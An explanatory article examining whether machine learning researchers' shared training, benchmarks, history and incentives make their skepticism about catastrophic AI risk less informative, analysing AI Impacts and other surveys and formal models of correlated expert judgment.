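# Machine learning's professional culture and skepticism about catastrophic AI risk

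## What machine learning practitioners believe about catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting harm, such as permanent human disempowerment. Researchers have argued about it for decades, and politicians and newspapers joined them in 2026. Whenever they argue about it, they ask what the people who build these systems think. Nearly all the systems in dispute come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn their behavior from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many machine learning practitioners (people who work as researchers or engineers in the field, at universities or companies) have long considered catastrophic risk unlikely or given it little attention.

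If a thousand machine learning practitioners called catastrophic AI risk negligible, their agreement would amount to somewhere between one and a thousand independent opinions, depending on how much of each person's judgment came from what they all share. A mistake in a shared source could mislead all of them at once. Practitioners do think for themselves, but they took similar courses, they publish at the same handful of conferences, and many of them work for the same few companies.

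Machine learning practitioners share a professional culture, meaning the training, standards of evidence, stories and rewards that members of a profession have in common. Any of these can be a common cause, a single factor that pushes many people's judgments the same way, whether or not those judgments are true. Four common causes may explain part of practitioners' agreement about catastrophic AI risk. First, machine learning courses teach students to fit models and measure errors, and leave little room for arguments about what very capable systems might do. Many of the AI experts whom Severin Field surveyed in 2025 had not encountered some basic concepts of safety research. Second, the field settles disputes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and nobody can test claims about extinction this way. Third, practitioners remember confident predictions about thinking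 machines that failed, and the "AI winters" that followed, when the field lost funding and reputation. Fourth, their salaries, grants and promotions depend on building more capable systems.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, advanced a version of the proposal in New Scientist in 2023. He has since become chief executive of Evitable, which the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes as a nonprofit working on societal-scale risks from AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made a related argument in "AI Risk Denialism". Both men think the risk is serious, so they have a reason to want an explanation of why so many colleagues disagree with them. That motive doesn't count against the explanation. But by calling the disagreement "denialism", Yampolskiy assumes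 that the risk is real. The proposal doesn't require this assumption, because a common cause can lead a whole profession to a true belief as easily as to a false one.

"Skepticism" covers at least three positions, which people hold for different reasons. Some skeptics, such as Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, think a catastrophe very improbable. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Others think a catastrophe could happen, but too far in the future to matter now. A third group declines to answer the question because they don't consider it a proper subject for scientific claims. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts,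 some called the risk low and the evidence very weak, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80%, and another group replied that far too little is known for any estimate. It would be wrong to count that last group as unconcerned, because declining to estimate the probability is different from saying it is low.

How broadly "catastrophic" is defined matters just as much. A study that MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026 defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Under that definition, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Someone could accept all 18 estimates and still find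 talk of human extinction absurd.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Explaining a shared skepticism about catastrophic AI risk first requires evidence that practitioners share it. The longest run of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two surveys drew only on researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. For the last two, AI Impacts expanded to six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, and contacted every recent author it could reach. All four surveys therefore leave out engineers who never publish research.

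AI Impacts asks survey respondents about the worst outcomes in two ways, which accounts of the survey often conflate. In one question, respondents suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they directly estimate the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three versions of this second question at random. The general version refers only to "future AI advances", another specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the last adds a limit of 100 years.

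| Round | Respondents | Question behind the usual figure | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment (general version) | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same as in 2023 | 10% |

A single line through the four medians therefore joins answers to two different questions. This mistake makes little difference up to 2023, because the median for the "extremely bad" question that year was also 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists medians of 5%, 5%, 10% and 5% for the four questions, with the 10% for the version about loss of control. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to end badly, so it cannot be more probable than a bad outcome overall. Different people answered the different versions, so no one necessarily contradicted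 themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent.

The most recent round is also the most useful here. AI Impacts fielded it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

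The median's rise from 5% to 10% is easy to overinterpret. People asked for a small probability tend to give a round number, so the median moves in jumps, and with 51% of the pooled answers at or above 10%, it only just reached that figure. The mean moved much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which borrows the general question, gives it as 16.2% for 2023. Opinion probably did shift, but in 2023 AI Impacts had already found that a third to a half of participants, depending on the question, gave 10% or more.

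Even so, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought high-level machine intelligence more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of these optimists put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Researchers can also give catastrophe some probability without accepting the best-known argument for it, the "intelligence explosion", which holds that AI systems that improve AI would soon far surpass human abilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, half of respondents rated this argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% rated it likely or quite likely.

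### A greatest worry and a probability

A University College London survey seems to point the other way. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Karanam answers no in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reporting that only 3.4% of 3,718 replies fell under existential risk. The share was much the same in universities and in industry. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

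The number is real, but it measures which harm worries researchers most, not how likely they think extinction is. The question "What worries you most?" lets each person name only one concern. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and a flood of fabricated video at near certainty may reasonably name the video. If every researcher in the sample had ranked extinction second, the survey would have recorded almost no concern about it. Worry also depends on how soon a harm will come, how vividly one can picture it and whether one's own work contributes to it, none of which a probability measures.

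Karanam's full table also supports a milder reading than her headline. Its percentages add up to about 137%, so a single reply could count under several headings, and even the most common heading covers barely a tenth of the replies. Existential risk accounts for 3.4% of replies, alignment and control (whether advanced AI will do what people want and stay under their control) for 4.0%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together they make up at most 8.4%, close to the share of the most common answers. Karanam notes that the larger group worried about control complicates the 3% figure. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

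The best evidence that the two surveys are compatible comes from AI Impacts' own respondents. When the 2024 round asked them about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said false information such as deepfakes deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. So these respondents, whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, rank their worries in roughly the same order as the people in the UCL survey, and the apparent conflict between 3% and 10% comes mostly from differences between the surveys' questions.

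### What researchers think their colleagues think

AI Impacts and UCL both surveyed AI researchers in general. The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, covered natural language processing, the part of the field that produced today's language models. Its 480 respondents marked whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

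The wording matters here too, because "plausible" has no number attached and a researcher who puts the chance at 5% might agree or disagree. The statement also sets a lower bar than the AI Impacts questions do, since a nuclear war need not end humanity or permanently disempower it. Most respondents still did not agree with it, which makes the result about the best survey evidence there is for a skeptical majority in a central part of the field. But the result predates ChatGPT by several months, and more than a third of respondents did agree.

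The "meta" in the title refers to respondents' guesses about how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On a wide range of issues, they guessed badly. They expected 47% of the field to believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but only 17% did. They also greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in the usefulness of benchmarks. Michael and colleagues stress these errors about scaling and benchmarks, which don't establish that researchers misjudge one another's views on catastrophe to the same degree. But the errors do show that a profession can be wrong about its own consensus. A practitioner's report that nobody serious in the field believes in catastrophic risk is therefore rather weak evidence about the field, though it is evidence about what that person's acquaintances believe.

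### Are the AI Impacts figures too high?

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have mostly argued that the surveys exaggerate concern. If the critics are right, practitioners are more uniformly skeptical than the medians suggest, and the proposal has more to explain.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He thinks many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some make respondents assume high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every researcher accepts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes this objection and the links between such research and effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources and has come to treat AI as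 a threat comparable to nuclear weapons.

The complaint about assumptions is correct for the five-way question, which asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. It does not apply to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, where a respondent who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0%. The two kinds of question gave similar medians in 2023, so the assumption cannot explain the 5%.

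Dietterich's broader point about framing is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of human extinction suggests the possibility to respondents, and those who have never considered it may give a small round number simply because they were asked. AI Impacts replies that in 2023 the median was the same 5% among respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against the suspicion that committed worriers drive the result, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection and may even support it. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, then for some of them 5% may be less a considered judgment than a default answer for a small chance.

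Other research gives some support to this doubt. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group's estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when its members first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts answers that a researcher who really believes the chance is one in a million, and feels bound to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. It adds that the many answers well above 10% cannot all be attempts to express a minuscule chance, and that nobody, to Grace's knowledge, has observed the effect again. These are fair points, but they support the claim that a large part of the field sees a real risk better than they support any particular number. Grace seems to agree. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk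 of extinction, researchers claim*, she calls the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" more telling than the exact percentage.

In 2016, the people who did not answer the survey outnumbered the respondents nearly four to one, and Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, wrote of their views that "we don't know". One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The 2024 round is more vulnerable to this bias than the previous one, with a response rate of 10% rather than 15%. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance come to about 760 people, a little under 4% of those AI Impacts invited. Any claim about the views of people who did not answer is an inference from the responses of those who did.

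If only a fifth of all invited researchers would give 10% or more, that fifth must have responded at slightly more than four times the rate of everyone else to make up 51% of the answers. Selection on that scale occurs when people know the subject in advance. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the program began and put the chance at about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap with the AI Impacts survey partly to self-selection, along with changes in wording and the two years between the surveys.

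AI Impacts tried to keep invitees from knowing its survey's subject in advance. The 2023 invitation referred to "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents could earn about $50, which gave people with little interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so skeptics did not quit in large numbers when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough ceiling on the share of safety researchers. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment. Some of the biases that AI Impacts did find would lower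 the survey's estimates of risk. For example, people who had taken their first degree in Asia responded less often than average and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

These checks show that the sample has no great surplus of worried people, but they cannot detect skeptics who recognized the survey, disliked its premises and deleted the email. Dietterich is a known case. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. From this, Grace allows that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts it is that many. If a tenth do, and all of them would have answered 0% while the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the median for the whole population would sit at about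 the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. The 2023 median would still be 5%, but the 2024 median would fall from 10% to a lower figure, because 49% of respondents that year gave answers below 10%.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that a different survey of machine learning researchers, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. That is less than half of AI Impacts' figure, but far above one in a million.

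The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Some of those people are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times. But he chose to work on the problem, and nobody knows how typical he is of Anthropic's engineers. The survey's own 10% figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute left out disempowerment when he told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". AI Impacts says that it cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, though it has some evidence that the share is low.

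### What practitioners agree on

When asked to name or rate their concerns, most practitioners put misuse, false information and similar harms ahead of an AI that escapes human control. Many still want more attention to safety. In 2016, 47% of the researchers surveyed wanted the field to give AI safety more priority than it had. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a later survey in which 68% did, and in the 2024 AI Impacts round 72% favored more safety research. The 2021 paper described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so researchers could support it without having extinction in mind. The 2024 respondents disagreed about whether to slow down. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one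 and 29% the current one.

Practitioners disagree about whether the probability is close to zero. Many think it is, and AI Impacts' data contain many answers of 0% and 1%. But half of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more, and they trained in the same field, published at the same conferences and lived through the same history. There is little newer evidence. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The poll is weak evidence because it was small and its question was loose, but it gives no sign that the profession is united in dismissing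 the risk.

A cause that affected all practitioners equally could explain the low ranking that most of them share, but not why one researcher answers 0% and another with a similar education answers 25%. Either the culture affects some practitioners more than others, or something besides the culture explains the difference.

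## How a shared cause lowers the evidence in agreement

Practitioners who agree that catastrophic AI risk is low may agree because it is low. Competent people who study the same question tend to reach the same correct conclusion. The practitioners' agreement is weaker evidence only to the extent that they would have agreed even if the risk were high.

To tell these situations apart, statisticians hold the truth fixed. Two people's judgments are independent given the truth if someone who already knows the right answer would learn nothing more about one person's judgment from the other's. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett (2019) gives the example of two students, Beth and Chad, taking a logic exam. Suppose each gets five problems in six right and they never influence each other. On yes-or-no problems they will still give the same answer 72% of the time (both are right in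 25 cases out of 36 and both wrong in one), so anyone who has seen Beth's answer can make a good guess at Chad's. The link between their answers comes entirely from both being good at logic, so it is no defect. Only independence given the truth is relevant, because even slightly reliable sources fail a test of plain independence, a point the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) credits to Richard Jeffrey in *Experts*.

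Barnett then supposes that the students have a teacher who explains some topics clearly and others badly. Beth and Chad still don't copy from each other, but they now tend to get the same problems wrong, so if Beth has made a mistake, Chad is more likely than usual to have made one too. The teacher is a common cause of their errors, even though neither student is lazy or dishonest.

### Counting the independent judgments in a survey

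A simple model shows how much such a common cause matters. Suppose each practitioner estimates the odds of a catastrophe and writes the answer as a logarithm, so that an influence that halves everyone's odds subtracts the same amount from every answer. Person i's answer is then

xᵢ = θ + S + eᵢ

where θ is the right answer, S is an error that everyone shares, and eᵢ is that person's own error. (Since a catastrophe happens once or never, the "right answer" here means the odds that a faultless reader of today's evidence would give.) The errors are unrelated to one another, and nobody knows in advance which way any of them points. The shared error has variance τ², meaning that τ² is its expected squared size, and each personal error has variance σ².

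A single practitioner's judgment therefore has error variance τ² + σ². Averaging n judgments makes the personal errors partly cancel, which shrinks their contribution to σ²/n. But the shared error sits in every answer and survives the averaging whole. The average has error variance

τ² + σ²/n

The error correlation, ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), is the fraction of one person's error variance that comes from the shared error. It runs from 0, when people's errors are unrelated, to 1, when everyone makes the same error.

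The effective number of judgments is the number of fully independent people, each as error-prone as one practitioner, whose average would be just as accurate. The average of m such people has error variance (τ² + σ²)/m. Setting this equal to τ² + σ²/n and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number equals n when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1. For any ρ between 0 and 1, it rises as more people answer but never exceeds 1/ρ.

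Even a small correlation between people's errors greatly reduces how much information a large group provides. The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.01, which would be almost impossible to notice between any two of them, they provide as much information as about 94 independent people. At 0.05 the figure is about 20, and at 0.1 it is about 10. At 0.1, the first hundred respondents already provide as much information as 9.2 independent people, so the other 1,480 add the equivalent of less than one more.

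Decision analysts have used models of this kind for decades. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) uses a general version that goes back to Robert Winkler in 1981 and to Robert Clemen and Winkler in 1985. In it, experts may differ in accuracy, and each pair may have its own correlation, which reflects shared sources of information or similar methods. For experts who are all alike, *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same ceiling of 1/ρ on what a large group can contribute. Survey statisticians call the denominator of the formula the "design effect", which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish in 1965. The mathematics isn't in dispute, but people can still disagree about the value of ρ and whether one value can describe a profession whose members work in very different places.

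The ceiling applies equally to high and low estimates of the risk. If the errors of AI Impacts' respondents are correlated, their median of 10% is as uncertain as a median of 0.1% would be, and the right answer could be higher or lower.

The effective number compares a group with one of its own members, so a low one doesn't show that the group's average is inaccurate. Suppose two professions have the same shared error, τ² = 1. In a quarrelsome profession σ² is 9, so ρ is 0.1 and the ceiling is ten, while in a harmonious one σ² is 1, so ρ is 0.5 and the ceiling is two. Yet the average of a very large survey would be equally accurate in both. Members of the harmonious profession are better judges individually, which leaves less for averaging to improve. Dependence and reliability are thus separate quantities, and anyone combining experts' opinions needs to know both. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*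 (2026) draws the same conclusion from Clemen and Winkler's later work, which found that experts with common backgrounds, methods or data supply redundant information.

### Why a survey can't reveal its own shared error

If everyone in a village sets their watch by the church clock, the watches may agree to within a minute. The villagers can compare them to find out how well the watches keep time, but not whether the church clock is fast.

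The same is true of the model, because subtracting one person's answer from another's cancels the shared error S and leaves eᵢ − eⱼ. The spread of answers in a survey can therefore be used to estimate σ² but not τ². The answers in the AI Impacts data are widely spread, so σ² is large. For any given τ², a larger σ² makes ρ smaller. But τ² is unknown, so the disagreement among researchers doesn't show that their shared error is small.

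Close agreement proves just as little. In a 2011 study cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that people who hear one another's estimates can converge without getting closer to the truth. In the model, conversation can reduce σ² without changing τ².

To learn how experts' errors are correlated, an analyst needs past cases with both the experts' reports and the true answers on record. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that if the experts' information can be correlated in any way once the truth is fixed, the number of cases needed to combine their forecasts nearly optimally grows exponentially with the number of experts. If the experts are independent given the truth, far fewer cases are needed, and the upper limit doesn't depend on the number of experts. There are no resolved cases for the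 question of whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe, so any estimate of ρ must come from other questions or from comparisons with other people, and its accuracy depends on how well the comparison fits.

### Ten skeptics

The effective number suits surveys that ask for estimates. People more often appeal to a headcount ("every serious researcher I know thinks it's nonsense"), which fits a yes-or-no model more naturally. In this model, a skeptic is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

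Suppose an unbiased judge will be skeptical with probability 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.4 if it is high. One such judge's skepticism is twice as probable if the risk is low, so it is evidence for low risk with a likelihood ratio of 2. If ten such judges are all skeptical, and their judgments are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A person who started at even odds would end up 99.9% sure that the risk is low.

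Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the professional culture makes everyone skeptical whether the risk is high or low, and a 0.7 chance that it has no effect. If the risk is low, the probability that all ten are skeptical is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.375. If the risk is high, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.3. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,024 to 1.25, and the person who started at even odds is now only 56% sure that the risk is low.

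In a variation on this model, the culture instead captures each person independently with probability 0.3. A practitioner is then skeptical with probability 0.86 if the risk is low (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) and 0.58 if it is high. Each skeptic contributes a ratio of about 1.48 instead of 2, and ten skeptics together give a ratio of about 51.

| Skeptics, all in agreement | No bias | Each captured separately (0.3) | All captured together (0.3) |
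|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.26 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.17 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,639 | 1.03 |

A single skeptic provides the same amount of evidence in both biased models, so an observer who looked at practitioners one by one could not tell which model applied. The models differ only in how much evidence agreement provides. Separate biases weaken each judgment, but enough agreeing judgments are still conclusive. A bias that practitioners may share also weakens each judgment, and it limits the total evidence their agreement can provide. In this example the limit is about 1.9, and three skeptics are enough to reach it.

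Each additional skeptic after the third lowers the ratio. Unbiased judges seldom all agree, even about a true claim, and ten out of ten would accept it only 11% of the time. As the number of skeptics grows without a dissenter, the culture becomes the better explanation for their agreement. After ten, someone who began at even odds about the risk should raise the probability that the culture accounts for everyone's skepticism from 30% to 89%.

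Surveys show that practitioners are not unanimous, so no culture has made all of them skeptical. In the model, a single dissenter rules out total capture, so nine skeptics and one dissenter give a ratio of about 171, compared with 1.25 for ten skeptics. A jump that large is reason to doubt the assumption that the culture, where it operates, makes everyone skeptical. If it instead makes each person skeptical with probability 0.95, ten skeptics out of ten give a ratio of 1.4, nine give about 3, and eight give nearly 8. Some dissent still makes the remaining skeptics more credible, because it suggests that people in the field are free to disagree, but the effect is much smaller.

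A culture that captures some unknown share of practitioners is closer to what the surveys show, and it is the "unknown" that causes the trouble. If the share were certain to be 30%, a large survey would find about 86% skeptics when the risk is low and 58% when it is high. A reader could easily tell which of these had happened and correct for the bias. The same would be true if everyone's odds were certain to be three times too low, since multiplying by three would repair them. (Total capture is the exception, because then the answers contain no trace of the truth to recover.)

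No such correction is possible when the share is unknown. Suppose a survey finds 80% skeptics. One would expect that result if the profession is unbiased and the risk is low, but also if the risk is high and the culture has captured two-thirds of practitioners, since all of them would be skeptical and so would 40% of the rest. Interviewing ten thousand more people would make the 80% estimate more precise, but choosing between the explanations requires evidence about the culture itself.

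### Too many witnesses

The rise and fall in the table's last column is an instance of a more general result. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines series of measurements that may share a hidden fault. Its simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from makers in either country who added the element themselves, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every result is positive, confidence in a British origin rises until the fifth test and then falls back toward 50%, because each further positive makes it increasingly likely that the pot came from one of these unusual makers.

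Gunn and colleagues then turn to police line-ups. They take the accuracy of witnesses from experiments with simulated crimes, in which 48% of subjects failed to pick out the culprit when he was present. They estimate that in an unbiased line-up, a witness picks an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They also assume that a few line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make a court 95% certain of his guilt. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, confidence in his guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

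These results depend on the fault making the test completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues also consider a fault that only makes the test less accurate on contaminated pots. As agreeing results accumulate, confidence then falls for a while because the fault looks more likely, but it later climbs back toward certainty because enough weak results add up. Similarly, suppose the culture, where it operates, makes each practitioner skeptical with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.90 if it is high. Ten skeptics then give a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favor of low risk, and fifty give about 15. Agreement among many practitioners is therefore much stronger evidence if the culture only weakens the link between their views and the truth than if it removes that link, provided that the observer knows how strong the remaining link is.

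A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, calls the mathematics behind the line-up example interesting but points out that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups. One commenter doubted that the police ever have enough witnesses for the effect to appear. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the 0.3 in the models above, which is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. Such models can show what would follow if machine learning had a shared fault of a certain size, but not whether it has one.

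Another commenter on the post made a point in Gunn and colleagues' favor: all the witnesses can err together even in a well-run line-up. The suspect only needs to have some striking feature, such as blond hair, that everyone remembers about the culprit.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a related result about juries in 2004. In the classical theory, which goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, the majority of a large jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is somewhat reliable and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List objected that jurors observe a shared body of evidence rather than the truth itself, so their votes are at best independent given that evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority then approaches but can't exceed the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. This limit applies even though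 no juror in the model is biased. Practitioners who all reason impeccably from what their field has observed would face the same limit, since adding more of them would not add to the observations.

### Do dependent believers count?

Philosophers have debated the same problem for a novice who can't assess the experts' reasons and has to go by who believes what. Goldman doubts that a novice should side with the larger group. He gives the example of a guru whose followers adopt all his beliefs. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they are right whenever he is, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds no evidence beyond his own word.

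1. A novice should weigh an expert's belief in a claim by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the belief is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.
2. When a second expert agrees with the first, the new ratio is the old one multiplied by a further factor. This factor is the probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is false.
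3. If the second expert would follow the first just as readily into error as into truth, the factor is 1.
4. The second expert's agreement then adds nothing.
5. A novice can't take it for granted that the factor is greater than 1.

Goldman notes that even someone who follows the first expert only 80% or 40% of the time adds no evidence, provided the percentage is the same for true and false claims. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

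In the model where the culture may capture everyone together, practitioners never consult one another, yet Goldman's factor is only 1.22 for the second skeptic and drops below 1 from the fourth on. After nine skeptics, a tenth is skeptical with probability 95% if the risk is low and 99.96% if it is high. The probability is higher in the high-risk case because nine skeptics in a row would be so unlikely there without capture that the culture has almost certainly captured everyone, which makes the tenth sure to be skeptical too.

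The part of Goldman's argument that matters most for a real profession is his claim that a novice can't assume experts are independent. John Pollock suggested to him that, without evidence to the contrary, one should treat experts as independent and count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group, and that novices can know this. He also warns that a bias affecting a whole discipline is harder for an outsider to detect than one expert's financial interest. Where scientists criticize one another's views, however, he allows that a presumption of partial independence "might well be in order". An expert can gain this independence by reaching the conclusion without relying on the others, or by testing a colleague's reasons against objections the colleague never considered.

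David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent believers never add evidence. He contends that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples of the guru and of rumors are unconvincing. The algebra is hard to fault, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but it is less clear that real followers fit it. People choose their gurus, and if followers would have left a guru who talked nonsense, their staying is some evidence that he doesn't. Likewise, people who repeat only the rumors they find credible filter out some of the others. Goldman's argument allows for this, because its premise covers only people who would accept a claim as readily if it were false as if it were true. But if few real people are so undiscriminating, his conclusion applies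 less widely than the examples suggest.

Thomas Kelly sided with Goldman on this question in 2010. "Numbers mean little in the absence of independence", he wrote, in a passage that Barnett quotes. Kelly thinks a reasonable person weighs both the arguments on a question and the opinions of others who have considered them. If many people reach the same view independently, their opinions can outweigh almost any argument. The less independent they are, the more the arguments should count. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that colleagues of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between truths of meaning and truths of fact), while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe that this was a coincidence. Kelly observes that students who defer to a wise teacher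 may well become more reliable by doing so, but their belief adds no evidence to the teacher's own.

On Kelly's view, a person who discounts practitioners' agreement about AI loses some of the reason to think the risk low and must rely more on the arguments, but doesn't gain a reason to think the risk high. People who think the risk high have also had teachers and colleagues in common, so their agreement needs the same discount.

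### Lackey's dilemma and Barnett's answer

Jennifer Lackey rejected the consensus in 2013. Barnett, who gives a full account of her argument, presents it as a dilemma about "epistemic peers", people who are equals in their evidence and in their ability to judge it. In the logic exam example, Chad might copy Beth's answer critically, either checking it or at least satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His agreement then gives an onlooker some evidence, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one, and a student whom someone has vetted is more likely to be right than one whom nobody has. Or Chad might copy blindly and would have copied any answer. His agreement is then worthless, but so is his way of forming beliefs, so he isn't Beth's peer. Lackey concludes that either way there is no need for a principle that dependent opinions of peers don't count. She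 also denies that an opinion's weight depends on how independent it is.

Her observation about critical reliance is surely right, and it matters for machine learning. A practitioner might first hear from a supervisor that talk of extinction is science fiction, then later read the arguments and find them weak. That practitioner has contributed something the supervisor did not, so counting the two as one person would be a mistake.

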